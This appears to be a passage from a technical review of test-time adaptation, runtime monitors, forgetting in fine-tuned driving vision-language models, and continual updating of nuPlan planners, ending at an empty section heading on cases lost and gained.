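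The improvement over the unchanged model was much smaller, at 2.4 points. Most of it came at night, when accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.7%. On SHIFT, AR-TTA gained about 2 to 3 points at night but lost 0.1 or 0.2 in cloudy, overcast and rainy daytime scenes. These losses are tiny, but they occur in conditions the unchanged model already handled well. AR-TTA was also slower, taking 67 seconds to process 10,000 small images that the unchanged model processed in 8.

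### Detection, segmentation and planning in 2025 and 2026

Recent work goes beyond cropped objects. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted an object detector to street photographs with artificial fog. The teacher proposes boxes around objects and keeps those with at least 30% confidence, and the student learns to find the same objects in a heavily altered copy of the image. Adaptation raised the detector's score from 56.1 to 57.6 mAP, about a third of the way to the 60.8 scored by a detector trained on labelled foggy images.

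The choice of detector mattered far more than the adaptation. Without any adaptation, the paper's detector beat every earlier adapted detector in the comparison, the best of which scored 45.5. The test took place after adaptation had finished, on a separate set of images, so the adapted detector's score doesn't measure how well it worked while it was changing.

On SHIFT, *Continual Adaptation* (2025) reports 39.5% for its detection method and 39.0% for an earlier one. Both methods adapt, so these figures don't show whether adapting is better than leaving the model unchanged, which is the more important comparison after AR-TTA's results. For segmentation, which labels every pixel, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* that a single confidence threshold can't suit classes and images of differing difficulty. They adjust the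 threshold for each class and image, and report better results than earlier methods in eight scenarios.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, adapting networks that turn camera images into a planned path. Its method reduces the entropy of the perception outputs and checks each proposed update without labels. At each step, it recalculates where the network would have predicted the car to be now, given the previous frame, and compares this with the car's actual position. It keeps the update only if this error falls, and otherwise restores the previous weights.

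Fang and colleagues tested six networks on recorded drives with severe artificial noise in the images. They report recovery, the share of the damage that adaptation undid. Average recovery was 36.4% for position error and 30.0% for collisions between the planned path and recorded traffic. One network raised the average for position error considerably by recovering 94.8% of an increase of only 2 centimetres. The other five averaged about 25%. For UniAD, a widely used network, noise raised the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation reduced it to 0.72%, still about two and a half times the original rate.

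One test ran a planner trained only on Boston data on recorded routes in three districts of Singapore. Adaptation reduced its errors in all three. The collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25% in One-North, but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in Holland Village. Because the change of location was natural, this is better evidence for driving than the noise tests, but the test was open-loop and covered one network.

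The closed-loop evidence is more limited. Five networks drove ten simulated routes with noisy images, and all five had a higher overall driving score with adaptation. The number of routes with a collision fell from seven to four for one network, fell by one for two others, and did not change for the remaining two. Where Fang and colleagues had tried several configurations, they reported the one that scored best with adaptation, which biases the comparison in favour of adaptation.

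### The validation problem

Test-time adaptation may change a model's weights within seconds of the start of the car's first journey. An hour later, the car is using weights that nobody has tested, and a second car that spent the hour on a highway is using different weights. A fleet of 3,000 cars that starts the day with one model could end it with 3,000 different ones, and regulators would find it hard to say which system they had approved.

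Engineers would have to validate the updating procedure for any sequence of images the cars might encounter. The order of the images matters as well as their content, because a model that reaches a tunnel after an hour of rain differs from one that reaches it after an hour of sun. Fang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by restoring the original weights at the start of every recorded scene. The scenes in their dataset last about 20 seconds, so their results don't show how a model would perform after adapting for a day.

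Crashes also become harder to investigate. To reproduce the car's behaviour, investigators need either the weights in use at the time of the crash or a complete sensor record from which to recalculate them.

### Limiting how far the model can move

Developers can restrict adaptation to a small fraction of the model's weights. Fang and colleagues adjust 30,208 of UniAD's 132 million weights. (Their paper reports an average of 0.11% across six networks, but the counts it lists give about 0.01%.) A copy of the 30,208 weights takes up about 120 kilobytes, so it is practical to record the changes. AR-TTA adapts all of a network's roughly 25 million weights, and each copy would take up about 100 megabytes.

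But a model with few adjustable weights can still fail badly. When AR-TTA adjusted only the first block of its network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell to 17.4%, compared with 56.5% for the unchanged model. Adjusting only γ and β throughout the network gave 75.1%. On CLAD-C, adjusting only γ and β removed most of the benefit of adaptation, leaving accuracy at 81.8%, half a point above no adaptation.

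A limit on how far weights can move prevents large cumulative changes only if it is measured from a fixed point. Fang and colleagues keep each adjustable weight within 0.005 of a moving average of its recent values. The average takes 20% of each new value, so it can move by up to 0.001 per update. After 1,000 updates in the same direction, a weight could have moved by 1, which is as large as the usual starting value of the scaling weights in these layers. They acknowledge that the method sets no overall bound relative to the original weights. Measuring the limit from the original weights would set one, but engineers still couldn't test every combination of 30,208 weights within it.

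Periodic reset returns the model to the version that engineers tested. In Lim and colleagues' hardest test, restoring ETA's original weights at fixed intervals raised its accuracy from 0.32% to 9.77%. However, accuracy drops suddenly after each reset, which could happen while the car is still in fog. Their own method reached 17.10% by resetting only when predictions become unusually concentrated in a few classes, and then restoring only the layers nearest the output. But this partial reset is harder to validate, because it creates an untested mixture of original and adapted layers, whereas a full reset restores a network with known test results.

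A fixed copy of the original model can also run alongside the adapted one. Lim and colleagues use the share of images on which the two models' outputs differ to judge how far conditions have changed. This share is ambiguous as an alarm, because the outputs also differ when adaptation has corrected a mistake. Running the second model also takes more computation.

The accept-or-reject check of Fang and colleagues is the most like a small release test, but it tests position error, which can fall while collisions rise. This happened when they ran a version of their method that used only the position check, both to propose updates and to accept them. Position error fell, but the collision rate rose slightly, from 0.95% without adaptation to 0.99%. The check can expose the network's mistakes in a recording because the recorded car's path doesn't depend on the network's plan. A car that follows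 its own plan will tend to be where the plan put it, even if the plan was bad, so the check may miss the mistake.

### Detecting when the model is out of its depth

Another kind of safeguard monitors the system without changing its updates. SafeML, an approach published in 2020, compares the distribution of current data with that of the training data. It can measure the difference with, for example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of training data and current data with values up to x. If 20% of the training images and 65% of the current images are darker than some level, D is at least 0.45. If the distance exceeds a chosen limit, the system can request more data or hand over control.

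A distance of this kind measures change, which is not always harmful. On SHIFT, the unchanged model still classified 97.5% of objects correctly in daytime rain, so an alarm triggered by that rain would have been of little use. Adapting the model creates another problem if the monitor compares the network's internal features, because a change in the weights can then increase the distance even when the weather stays the same.

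Drift detection can also control when a model adapts. *When to Adapt* (2026) calls updating on every frame impractical for real robots because it slows the model's responses. It describes an earlier detector that compares the average features of consecutive batches and triggers when the difference exceeds a multiple of the recent average difference. This detector could miss a gradual change such as dusk, because each batch is so similar to the last.

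Because error is the real concern, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate it directly. Its monitor counts how often the adapted model's confidence falls below a threshold, which it keeps recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from before deployment. From this count it calculates a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment, and it raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. In experiments on photographs and satellite images, the monitor raised no alarm during harmless changes and detected a deliberately induced collapse.

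Averaging over the whole period delays the alarm. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate and the alarm limit is 15%. If it works normally for an hour at ten images a second and then gets every image wrong, the average takes about three and a half minutes to pass the limit. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that such delays may be too long where late detection is harmful. Their guarantee against false alarms assumes that the data are independent, but consecutive frames from a car are not. Checking its other main assumption requires labelled data from the road.

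### A failure predictor that learns

*Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Stocco and Tonella, studies a monitor that predicts when a car is about to fail. The monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder trains only on normal driving, it reconstructs unfamiliar scenes badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers a warning. In the simulator, a steering network that takes a bend at 30 miles per hour in sunshine leaves the track in rain, and the monitor has to warn of this beforehand.

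The monitor also gives many warnings when the car is driving well, so Stocco and Tonella update it with data collected during use. When it gives a warning, their system checks how well the car is driving, using either the car's distance from the centre of the lane or the steering network's uncertainty. If the driving looks good, the system treats the warning as a false alarm and retrains the monitor on those images. In tests on three tracks, they report far fewer false alarms and no loss in the monitor's ability to predict failures up to several seconds ahead.

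Good driving doesn't prove that a warning was false. A car may get round a wet bend by luck, and retraining on that bend makes the monitor less likely to give a warning there next time. Using the steering network's uncertainty is even riskier. If the network is confident and wrong, its confidence helps to suppress warnings from the monitor that should catch the mistake. The network and the monitor then no longer fail independently, which was the reason for having a separate monitor.

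Stocco and Tonella list revalidation of the new monitor as one of four open challenges, but their study addresses only the choice of training data. One way to revalidate the monitor would be to exclude a set of recorded failures from retraining and test every new version on that set. This works while the driving network stays fixed. If the driving network also adapts, it may handle some of the old failures and produce new ones, in which case the set no longer represents what the monitor has to predict. It is more defensible to retrain the monitor offline, test it together with one version of the driving network, and keep both fixed until the next release.

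### A fallback that does not adapt

If a second learning monitor is added to check the first, it needs validation too. The system therefore needs at least one part that engineers have verified separately and that doesn't change in use. This could be a simple controller that slows the car to a stop in its lane when a monitor raises an alarm. Its task is much narrower than ordinary driving, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly.

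A fallback such as an emergency stop helps only if a monitor triggers it when the adapted model fails, for example by no longer detecting pedestrians. The fallback also needs information about the road. If that comes from the adapted model, both can fail together, so the fallback would need its own fixed perception model or a sensor whose processing doesn't adapt. Stopping isn't always safe, for instance in a tunnel or a fast lane, so frequent false alarms would also be dangerous.

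With these protections, a narrow form of learning on the vehicle could be defensible. openpilot's steering-delay program, which adjusts one number, is much easier to bound than a perception network. For perception, a company could run the adapted copy in shadow mode and send engineers the cases where its outputs differ from the unchanged model's, so they can label them. The adaptation wouldn't improve the car's driving on that journey, but the data could improve the next offline update.

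## Fidelity Driving Bench: what fine-tuned models forget about rare scenes

Developers increasingly start an offline update from a vision-language model rather than a driving network, as Waymo did with Gemini, because it has learned from a huge range of images and text and may recognise things that hardly ever appear in driving data. Ordinary detectors do badly on such things. *VLM-C4L* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that six detectors trained on Waymo's public dataset had an average recall of 47% to 50% on Waymo's images but only 4% to 8% on the unusual objects in CODA, a collection of rare driving scenes.

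A general model still needs some training for driving. *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) reports near-zero results on safety-critical driving events before such training. But fine-tuning can cause forgetting: a model could get better at questions about traffic lights while losing the ability to recognise a rock in the road. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Fidelity Driving Bench to measure this loss in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*.

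### How the benchmark finds rare scenes

The team gathered about 200,000 scenes from 15 sources. A language model read the written description of each scene and listed its elements, such as vehicles, signs and animals. Each element e has a rarity of

r(e) = log[(N + α) / (nₑ + α)]

where N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain e, and α is a small constant that avoids division by zero. The score of a whole image is

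R = Σ r(e) × (k + 1) / [k(1 − b + b × n/n̄) + 1]

where n is the number of objects in the image and n̄ is the average number per image. The constants k and b determine how much the score falls when an image is crowded.

Suppose that 180,000 of 200,000 images contain cars, 100,000 contain traffic lights and 20 contain geese. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the rarities are 0.11, 0.69 and 9.16. An image with all three and an average number of objects scores 9.96, and the same image without the geese scores 0.80. If the image with geese has twice the average number of objects, then with k = 1.5 and b = 0.75 its score falls to 6.9. This correction for object count stops a long list of common objects from making an image look rare. It also ranks geese on a crowded street below geese on an empty one, although a driver on the crowded street has less room to avoid them.

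Mao and colleagues took the 2,500 or so highest-scoring images and used Qwen3VL-235B, a large vision-language model, to draft a description and a list of noteworthy objects for each. They corrected the drafts by hand and kept 1,000 images for the test. They cleaned the remaining scenes to make a training set of 180,000 scenes with 900,000 questions and answers.

### Recall and retention

In the main test, a model names the important objects in an image without any hints. A second language model, the judge, compares the answer with the reference list and gives each listed object a score s of 1 if the answer clearly mentions it, 0.5 if it does so vaguely and 0 if it doesn't. Noteworthy-object recall is the average of s over all the listed objects. The knowledge retention rate is

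retention = recall after fine-tuning / recall of the original model.

Unlike BWT, which tracks changes during a sequence of tasks, this is a single ratio with the general model as the baseline.

InternVL3-8B, an open general model, has a recall of 55.2. RecogDrive-8B, the same model fine-tuned on 13 driving datasets, has a recall of 41.3, which is 74.8% of the original (the paper gives 74%). In one example, RecogDrive missed kerbs and rocks that the original model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path. But its score on questions about traffic rose from 42.4 to 45.5, so a developer who tested only those questions would have seen an improvement.

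The other models lost at least as much. The table recalculates each rate from the recall scores.

| Driving model | Recall before | Recall after | Retention | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive-8B | 55.2 | 41.3 | 75% | 13 datasets |
| RecogDrive-2B | 50.8 | 36.1 | 71% | 13 datasets |
| ImpromptuVLA-3B | 36.8 | 25.2 | 68% | 1 dataset, from 8 sources |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 47.7 | 32.2 | 68% | 1 dataset, from 8 sources |
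| Mini-InternVL (BDD-X) | 37.1 | 19.8 | 53% | 1 dataset |
| SafeAuto (DriveLM) | 19.1 | 8.3 | 43% | 1 dataset |
| Mini-InternVL (DriveLM) | 37.1 | 13.3 | 36% | 1 dataset |
| SafeAuto (BDD-X) | 19.1 | 6.1 | 32% | 1 dataset |
| WiseAD | 19.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 3 datasets |

The paper's own range is 30% to 74%, but its figure of 30% for WiseAD doesn't match the recall scores it reports.

A high retention rate doesn't imply a good model. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-OV-0.5B, a very small model, retained 71% of its recall and ended at 18.6. InternVL3-2B retained only 61% but ended at 30.8.

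### Does varied training data help?

Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data are crucial for limiting forgetting. The table broadly fits this, since the models trained on the most sources retained the most. But those models also differ in their starting point and training method, and WiseAD retained the least despite training on three datasets. When a model was trained on a single dataset, the choice of dataset also mattered, but not in a consistent direction. Mini-InternVL retained more after training on BDD-X than on DriveLM, while SafeAuto retained more after training on DriveLM.

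Comparisons with the same starting model are more informative, but their results are mixed. ImpromptuVLA-3B, a fully fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5VL-3B, retained 68.4%. When the team fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5VL-3B on its own, more varied collection, the model retained 64.3%. With the team's own training method, the model retained more after training on the new collection (79.0%) than on ImpromptuVLA's data (76.0%). Variety may help, but on this evidence the training method has a larger effect.

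### LoRA and the Drive Expert Adapter

The results for Qwen2.5VL-3B give little evidence that LoRA protects the knowledge in the original weights, even though it leaves those weights fixed.

| Version | Recall | Retention | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Expert module alone | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 |
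| Drive Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

The paper says LoRA retains more than full fine-tuning, but here the difference in recall is only 0.2 points. If the test images contained 5,000 listed objects, sampling error would be about 0.6 points on each score. LoRA lost about as much recall as full fine-tuning and also made the model worse at traffic questions, as it did for four of the six models in the team's LoRA experiments. The old knowledge may still be in the fixed weights, but the adapter changes how the model uses it.

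The team's remedy, the Drive Expert Adapter, also keeps the original model frozen. It has two parts. One stores a set of learned prompts and places those that best match the question before the question. The other contains several LoRA adapters, called experts, and a small network that sets how much each expert contributes, based on the scene and the prompt. The experts might specialise in busy junctions, motorway merges or bad weather.

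This combination did best on traffic questions and retained 79% of recall. Mao and colleagues say it resolves the trade-off between learning and forgetting, but recall still fell by 7.8 points, compared with 13.2 under full fine-tuning, so it prevented about two-fifths of the loss. It also gives validators a new component to check, the network that chooses the experts. That network has seen few rare scenes, where a bad choice would matter most.

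Other teams have trained models that forgot less, although they didn't test them on these images. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added general images and questions to the driving data, making up about 31% of the training examples, which works much like replay. Their model averaged 66.4 on ten general tests, compared with 67.4 for the original model. Hu and colleagues replayed selected Waymo images while teaching detectors to cope with glare and fog, and report scores close to those in normal conditions. Glare and fog reduce visibility, though, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects.

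In *AutoMoT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze the vision-language model completely and trained a separate network to plan from its internal signals. The system succeeded on 70% of routes in a closed-loop simulator test, compared with 67% for the best earlier systems, so freezing need not make driving worse. When they instead fine-tuned the same vision-language model on two driving datasets, its score for counting objects in photographs fell from 81.4 to 52.4, but its score on science questions fell only from 88.6 to 87.8. Forgetting can be severe in one ability and almost absent in another, so a general test may miss it.

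### What the recall score measures

A fall in recall doesn't prove that a model can no longer recognise an object. The answers are free text, and recall doesn't penalise naming objects that aren't there, which favours models that write long lists. Fine-tuning on short driving answers could make a model list fewer objects without changing what it can recognise. *VLM-AutoDrive* describes a related effect, in which training only on multiple-choice questions weakened a model's ability to follow open-ended instructions.

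Asking directly whether there is a rock in the lane would help to separate forgetting from brevity, but a model may say yes when there is no rock. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) asked six open models yes-or-no questions about bad weather. InternVL3-8B, which RecogDrive-8B is built on, was right 86% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 67% when it was no. A direct test would therefore need many images without the rock.

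The judge is a smaller worry. One Qwen model produced the published scores and another drafted the reference lists, so the scoring might favour answers in a similar style. The team got nearly the same ranking with judges from Google and OpenAI. However, all the judges used the same lists, so none could give credit for an object that both the drafting model and the human checkers had missed.

Rarity is also a poor guide to danger. A ship in a harbour beside the road has a high rarity score but no effect on the car. A child stepping out from behind a parked van gets a low score, because the formula adds up the elements of a scene regardless of their arrangement, and these elements are common. Unlike the rarity score, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between objects that affect the car now, objects that could soon do so, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing,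 and objects that are merely visible.

The results of Chembu and colleagues are evidence against a more favourable explanation for the fall in recall, that driving models learn to ignore what doesn't matter. The ten driving models in their test tended to treat irrelevant objects as causes of the car's behaviour, whereas the three general models tended to dismiss objects too readily. In four comparisons between a driving model and a general model with the same language backbone, the driving model was 2 to 34 points less accurate on questions of cause and effect. Some of that gap may be due to formatting, because answers that the software couldn't parse counted as wrong.

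### From naming a hazard to avoiding it

These studies consistently found that fine-tuning for driving can damage a model's answers, but there is much weaker evidence that better answers mean better driving. Across the 13 models that Chembu and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the planned path was −0.1, close to zero. In closed-loop tests by Zhou and colleagues, Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-1.5 had a better overall score than their own model, but it averaged only 14.7 on the general tests, partly because it didn't follow the required answer formats.

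One explanation is that some planners barely use visual input. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained one driving model with images and written reasoning, and another with only text about the car's speed, past positions and route. The second model's planning scores matched or exceeded the first's. A planning test that a model can pass without images can't show whether the model has forgotten how to recognize a rock.

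*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested reactions directly by inserting a pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, where the recorded car was about to drive, and comparing each model's plan with its plan for the original image. RecogDrive-2B, which retained 71% of its recall on Fidelity Driving Bench, hardly reacted. When the car would reach a standing pedestrian in two seconds, seeing the pedestrian raised the share of safe plans by 0.4 percentage points. Two Alpamayo models did better, and their written reasoning usually mentioned the pedestrian, but in the best case 62% of the plans were still unsafe.

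Forgetting can't fully explain these failures, since the Alpamayo models named the hazard but mostly failed to act on it. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly retrained only the part of RecogDrive that produces the path, using the edited images. The model learned to brake hard, including for kinds of object absent from that training and in unedited scenes, with almost no loss in ordinary driving. The rest of the network evidently still carried enough information about the obstacles, but the model had lacked practice in responding to them.

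That retraining was designed to improve reactions to hazards. An update made for another purpose could weaken them, so developers need to compare reactions before and after it. For a car in service, the baseline has to be the deployed model, because the general model can barely plan a path. In Chembu and colleagues' test, InternVL-3.5-8B's planned positions were off by 7.7 metres on average, compared with 1.2 metres for RecogDrive. An update to RecogDrive-8B could keep the same 74% retention rate and still miss rocks that the deployed version recognised, if it had learned to name an equal number of other things.

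## ContinualDrive: do updates improve a planner already in service?

ContinualDrive, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026, uses the deployed model as its baseline. They took two trained planners, updated each repeatedly with recorded driving, and tested whether it drove better than the original version. None of the 24 core runs showed a measurable improvement.

Both planners receive a list of nearby road users, a map and a route instead of camera images, and produce a path for the next few seconds. Both learn by imitation, so training rewards them for matching what a human driver did. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced PlanTF, which uses a transformer network. Diffusion Planner, from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), starts with random noise and turns it into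 a path in small steps.

### How nuPlan scores a planner

Both planners run in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In ContinualDrive's closed-loop tests, the planner controls one car for 20 seconds in a scene from those recordings. In the non-reactive test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive test, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that makes a car keep its distance from the one ahead. Scores below are from the non-reactive test unless noted otherwise.

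The closed-loop score for a scenario runs from 0 to 1:

score = (product of penalties) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

The weights come from *CaRL* (2025) and the thresholds from *Driving is a Game* (2025), two papers on other planners. Leaving the drivable area sets a penalty factor to 0, and so does covering less than 20% of the distance the human driver covered. Driving between 2 and 6 metres in oncoming traffic halves the score, and more than 6 metres reduces it to 0. Collisions that are the planner's fault also carry a penalty. The time-to-collision term is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from a collision, and 0 otherwise.

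Suppose a planner covers 80% of the human driver's distance, keeps a safe gap and obeys the speed limit, but brakes too harshly to count as comfortable. It scores (4 + 5 + 4 + 0)/16 = 0.81. If it also strays 3 metres into oncoming traffic, it scores 0.41, and if it leaves the road, it scores 0. Without the progress penalty, a car that never moved could score 11/16. Even with the penalty, the score favours cautious driving over human-like driving, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark.

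Li and colleagues also count how many scenarios a planner passes. A planner passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays on the road, drives in the right direction, and covers at least 20% of the human driver's distance.

### Seven updates, four methods

The deployed Diffusion Planner is the published model. The deployed PlanTF is a version that the team trained on 300,000 samples from three kinds of scene. The team then updated each planner on seven groups of new recordings, one after another, with 413,939 samples in all. The groups' names, such as "following a lead vehicle", "waiting for a pedestrian to cross" and "stationary in traffic", describe their contents poorly. In five of the seven, fewer than 5% of the training samples carry the label in the group's name, and 93% of the samples in the "following a lead vehicle" group have no lead vehicle. The team used an eighth group, high-speed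 driving, only for testing, to check whether the updates damage abilities they don't train.

ContinualDrive compares four ways of updating a planner. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A second method trains only adapters, which have 1.6% as many weights as PlanTF and 0.6% as many as Diffusion Planner. A third adds replay to the adapters, storing 512 samples from each completed group.

The remaining method, gradient projection, restricts the directions in which the adapters can change. A layer multiplies its input x by its weights W, so a change ΔW alters the output by ΔW·x. If the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that cover the main directions of the old inputs, replacing the gradient G with G(I − BBᵀ) removes the part that would alter outputs for those inputs. The removal is imperfect here because the optimiser then rescales each number in the gradient separately. In one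 run the team traced, about 10% of the change in the adapters' input layers was still along those main directions.

None of the methods stores anything from the deployed model's original training, so replay and projection protect only what the planner learned from earlier updates. They do nothing during the first update.

ContinualDrive tests two planners with four methods each and runs each of the eight combinations three times: twice with the groups in the same order but different random seeds, and once with the order reversed. The core panel of closed-loop tests has 64 scenarios, eight per group, and 56 of them belong to the seven trained groups. A larger panel has 720 scenarios, including those 64, and 630 of the 720 belong to the trained groups. ContinualDrive uses the larger panel only for the deployed models and the final models from the main run (the first of the two seeds).

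| Main run | PlanTF, 56 scenarios | Passes lost / gained | PlanTF, 630 scenarios | Diffusion Planner, 56 scenarios | Passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner, 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 0.528 | – | 0.551 | 0.823 | – | 0.851 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.310 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 | 0.538 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.434 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 | 0.330 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.496 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 | 0.820 |
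| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.482 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 | 0.829 |

All 12 PlanTF runs finished below the deployed model. These losses can't be explained by a starting score near the maximum, because the deployed PlanTF failed 24 of the 56 scenarios. Diffusion Planner with replay or projection finished the main run slightly above the deployed model, but the differences were far too small to distinguish from chance. Li and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for the change in score and in pass rate for each of the 24 runs, with and without reactive traffic. None of the 96 intervals was entirely above zero.

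With 56 scenarios, "no measurable improvement" is weak evidence that the updates didn't help. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner, so a real gain of 0.05 would probably have gone unnoticed.

The larger panel is therefore more informative, and all eight final models scored below the deployed ones on it. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this panel, but scaling its variance estimates to 90 scenarios per group suggests that the panel could reliably detect changes of about 0.024 for Diffusion Planner with replay and 0.030 with projection. So the drop of 0.031 with replay is probably real, while the drop of 0.021 with projection could be chance.

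### Why open-loop tests approved worse planners

The team also gave every model an open-loop test on 5,120 recorded samples. The measure was average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions and the positions of the recorded car:

ADE = 1/T × Σₜ ‖planned positionₜ − recorded positionₜ‖

Six of the 12 final PlanTF models had a lower ADE than the deployed model, so a company that released any update with a lower ADE would have released all six. Yet all six had a lower closed-loop score and a lower pass rate than the deployed model, with or without reactive traffic. Each failed 7 to 12 of the 32 scenarios that the deployed model had passed, and passed 2 to 8 of the 24 it had failed.

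With replay, for example, PlanTF's error in the main run fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, but its closed-loop score also fell, from 0.528 to 0.454. An average distance doesn't show whether the path crosses a kerb or leads to a collision, and the planner's errors can't add up in an open-loop test. Four of the six approved models came from the reversed order, which ends on a group of junction scenes similar to those PlanTF had trained on before deployment. Ending on those scenes probably helped PlanTF match recorded paths, but evidently didn't make it drive better.

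The last update of PlanTF with plain adapters showed the opposite disagreement. It increased the error by 1.56 metres on the 48 scenarios outside the group the planner was learning, but in closed loop the planner passed 13 more of those scenarios and failed none that it had passed before.

A stricter rule would release an update only if the whole confidence interval for its error showed an improvement. This rule approves two PlanTF models when applied to the planned paths in the 56 scenarios. Both scored 0.074 lower than the deployed model in closed loop, although chance could explain either difference.

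Open-loop error ranked the 12 PlanTF runs in much the same order as the closed-loop score, with a rank correlation of 0.77. It was less reliable for deciding whether a model should replace the deployed one, because the best of a bad set could still have a lower error than the deployed model. For Diffusion Planner, the error clearly identified the four runs that collapsed. Without those four, the rank correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.29, so the error was a poor guide to smaller changes.

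Other nuPlan results are consistent with this. In the public challenge described in *Towards learning-based planning*, most entries did well in open loop but significantly worse in closed loop. *LAP* (2025), which introduces a faster diffusion planner, omits the open-loop score because that score is only weakly related to driving performance.

### How backward transfer misses the loss

BWT takes no account of the deployed model, but it is one part of the identity given earlier for the total change from that model. With seven groups, of which the last has no time to be forgotten, the identity becomes

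final change = change at learning + 6/7 × BWT.

| Result | Change at learning | BWT | 6/7 × BWT | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all 12 runs, closed-loop score | −0.130 | −0.007 | −0.006 | −0.135 |
| PlanTF, all 12 runs, reduction in open-loop error (m) | +1.09 | −1.23 | −1.05 | +0.04 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters, main run | −0.062 | −0.517 | −0.443 | −0.505 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters, reversed order | −0.106 | +0.068 | +0.058 | −0.048 |

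(The first row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) PlanTF's closed-loop BWT was almost zero, so a standard evaluation would report no forgetting, yet the planner had lost a quarter of its score. BWT excludes nearly all of that loss because it measures change from the score just after PlanTF learned each group, and the score had already dropped by then. In open loop, the same runs show clear improvement as each group is learned, then clear forgetting, with almost no overall change.

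In the main run, BWT detects the collapse of Diffusion Planner with plain adapters because the collapse happened after the model had learned the other groups. In the reversed order, BWT is positive, which is normally a good sign, but the final model scored below the deployed one.

Performance also fell on the high-speed group, and BWT can't include this loss because no update trains on that group. With replay, Diffusion Planner's open-loop error there rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres in the main run. The planner still passed all eight high-speed scenarios in closed loop, but its score fell from 0.984 to 0.934.

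### The effect of task order

Most of the apparent advantage of replay for Diffusion Planner depends on when the planner trains on the "stationary in traffic" group. The team ran another training order, with this group fourth.

| Diffusion Planner, final score | Stationary last, seed 1 | Stationary last, seed 2 | Stationary first | Stationary fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 | 0.698 |
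| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 | 0.770 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 0.817 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 | 0.780 |

Replay finishes about 0.5 ahead of plain adapters, out of a maximum of 1, when the stationary group comes last, but the difference is 0.01 when that group comes first.

The damage happens in every training order. When the group came fourth, its update raised the plain adapters' average open-loop error from 3.9 to 12.6 metres, and the next update brought it back to 3.7. The final model had recovered, but a company that released every version would have put the damaged one on the road. The error increased most in high-speed driving. The planner may have learned to move too slowly, although only 4% of the group's training samples are labelled as stationary in traffic. The group's size doesn't fully explain the damage either. When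 every group had 10,000 samples, this update still increased the error on the other groups by 3.9 metres, about seven times as much as any other update in that run.

Replay and projection prevented the collapse when the stationary group came fourth or last. But in the main run, no method reduced the planner's open-loop error on that group by more than 2 centimetres. The final models with replay and projection did not drive measurably better than the plain-adapter model did before this last update. A release test that rejected the update would have served the company about as well as either method.

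The order changed the ranking of the four methods far more than the random seed did. Li and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), averaged over nine open- and closed-loop measures. Agreement between the two seeds was 0.95 for PlanTF and 0.84 for Diffusion Planner, while agreement between the main and reversed orders was 0.41 and −0.03, respectively. They also tested 83 claims that one method beats another on some measure, and only nine held up under both a change of seed and a change of order.

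The verdict can also depend on whether evaluators score only the final version or average all seven. At the end of the main run, PlanTF with replay was 0.076 ahead of PlanTF with plain adapters, but the interval (−0.033 to +0.186) included zero. Averaged over all seven versions, the lead was 0.068 with an interval from 0.022 to 0.114, so replay was measurably better. For Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning beat plain adapters by 0.220 at the end but was 0.054 behind on average, because the adapters did well until the last update. This reversal is statistically borderline after correcting for the number of comparisons. As with CLAD-C's score, the average is the right measure only if every version would have gone into service.

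### Cases lost and gained

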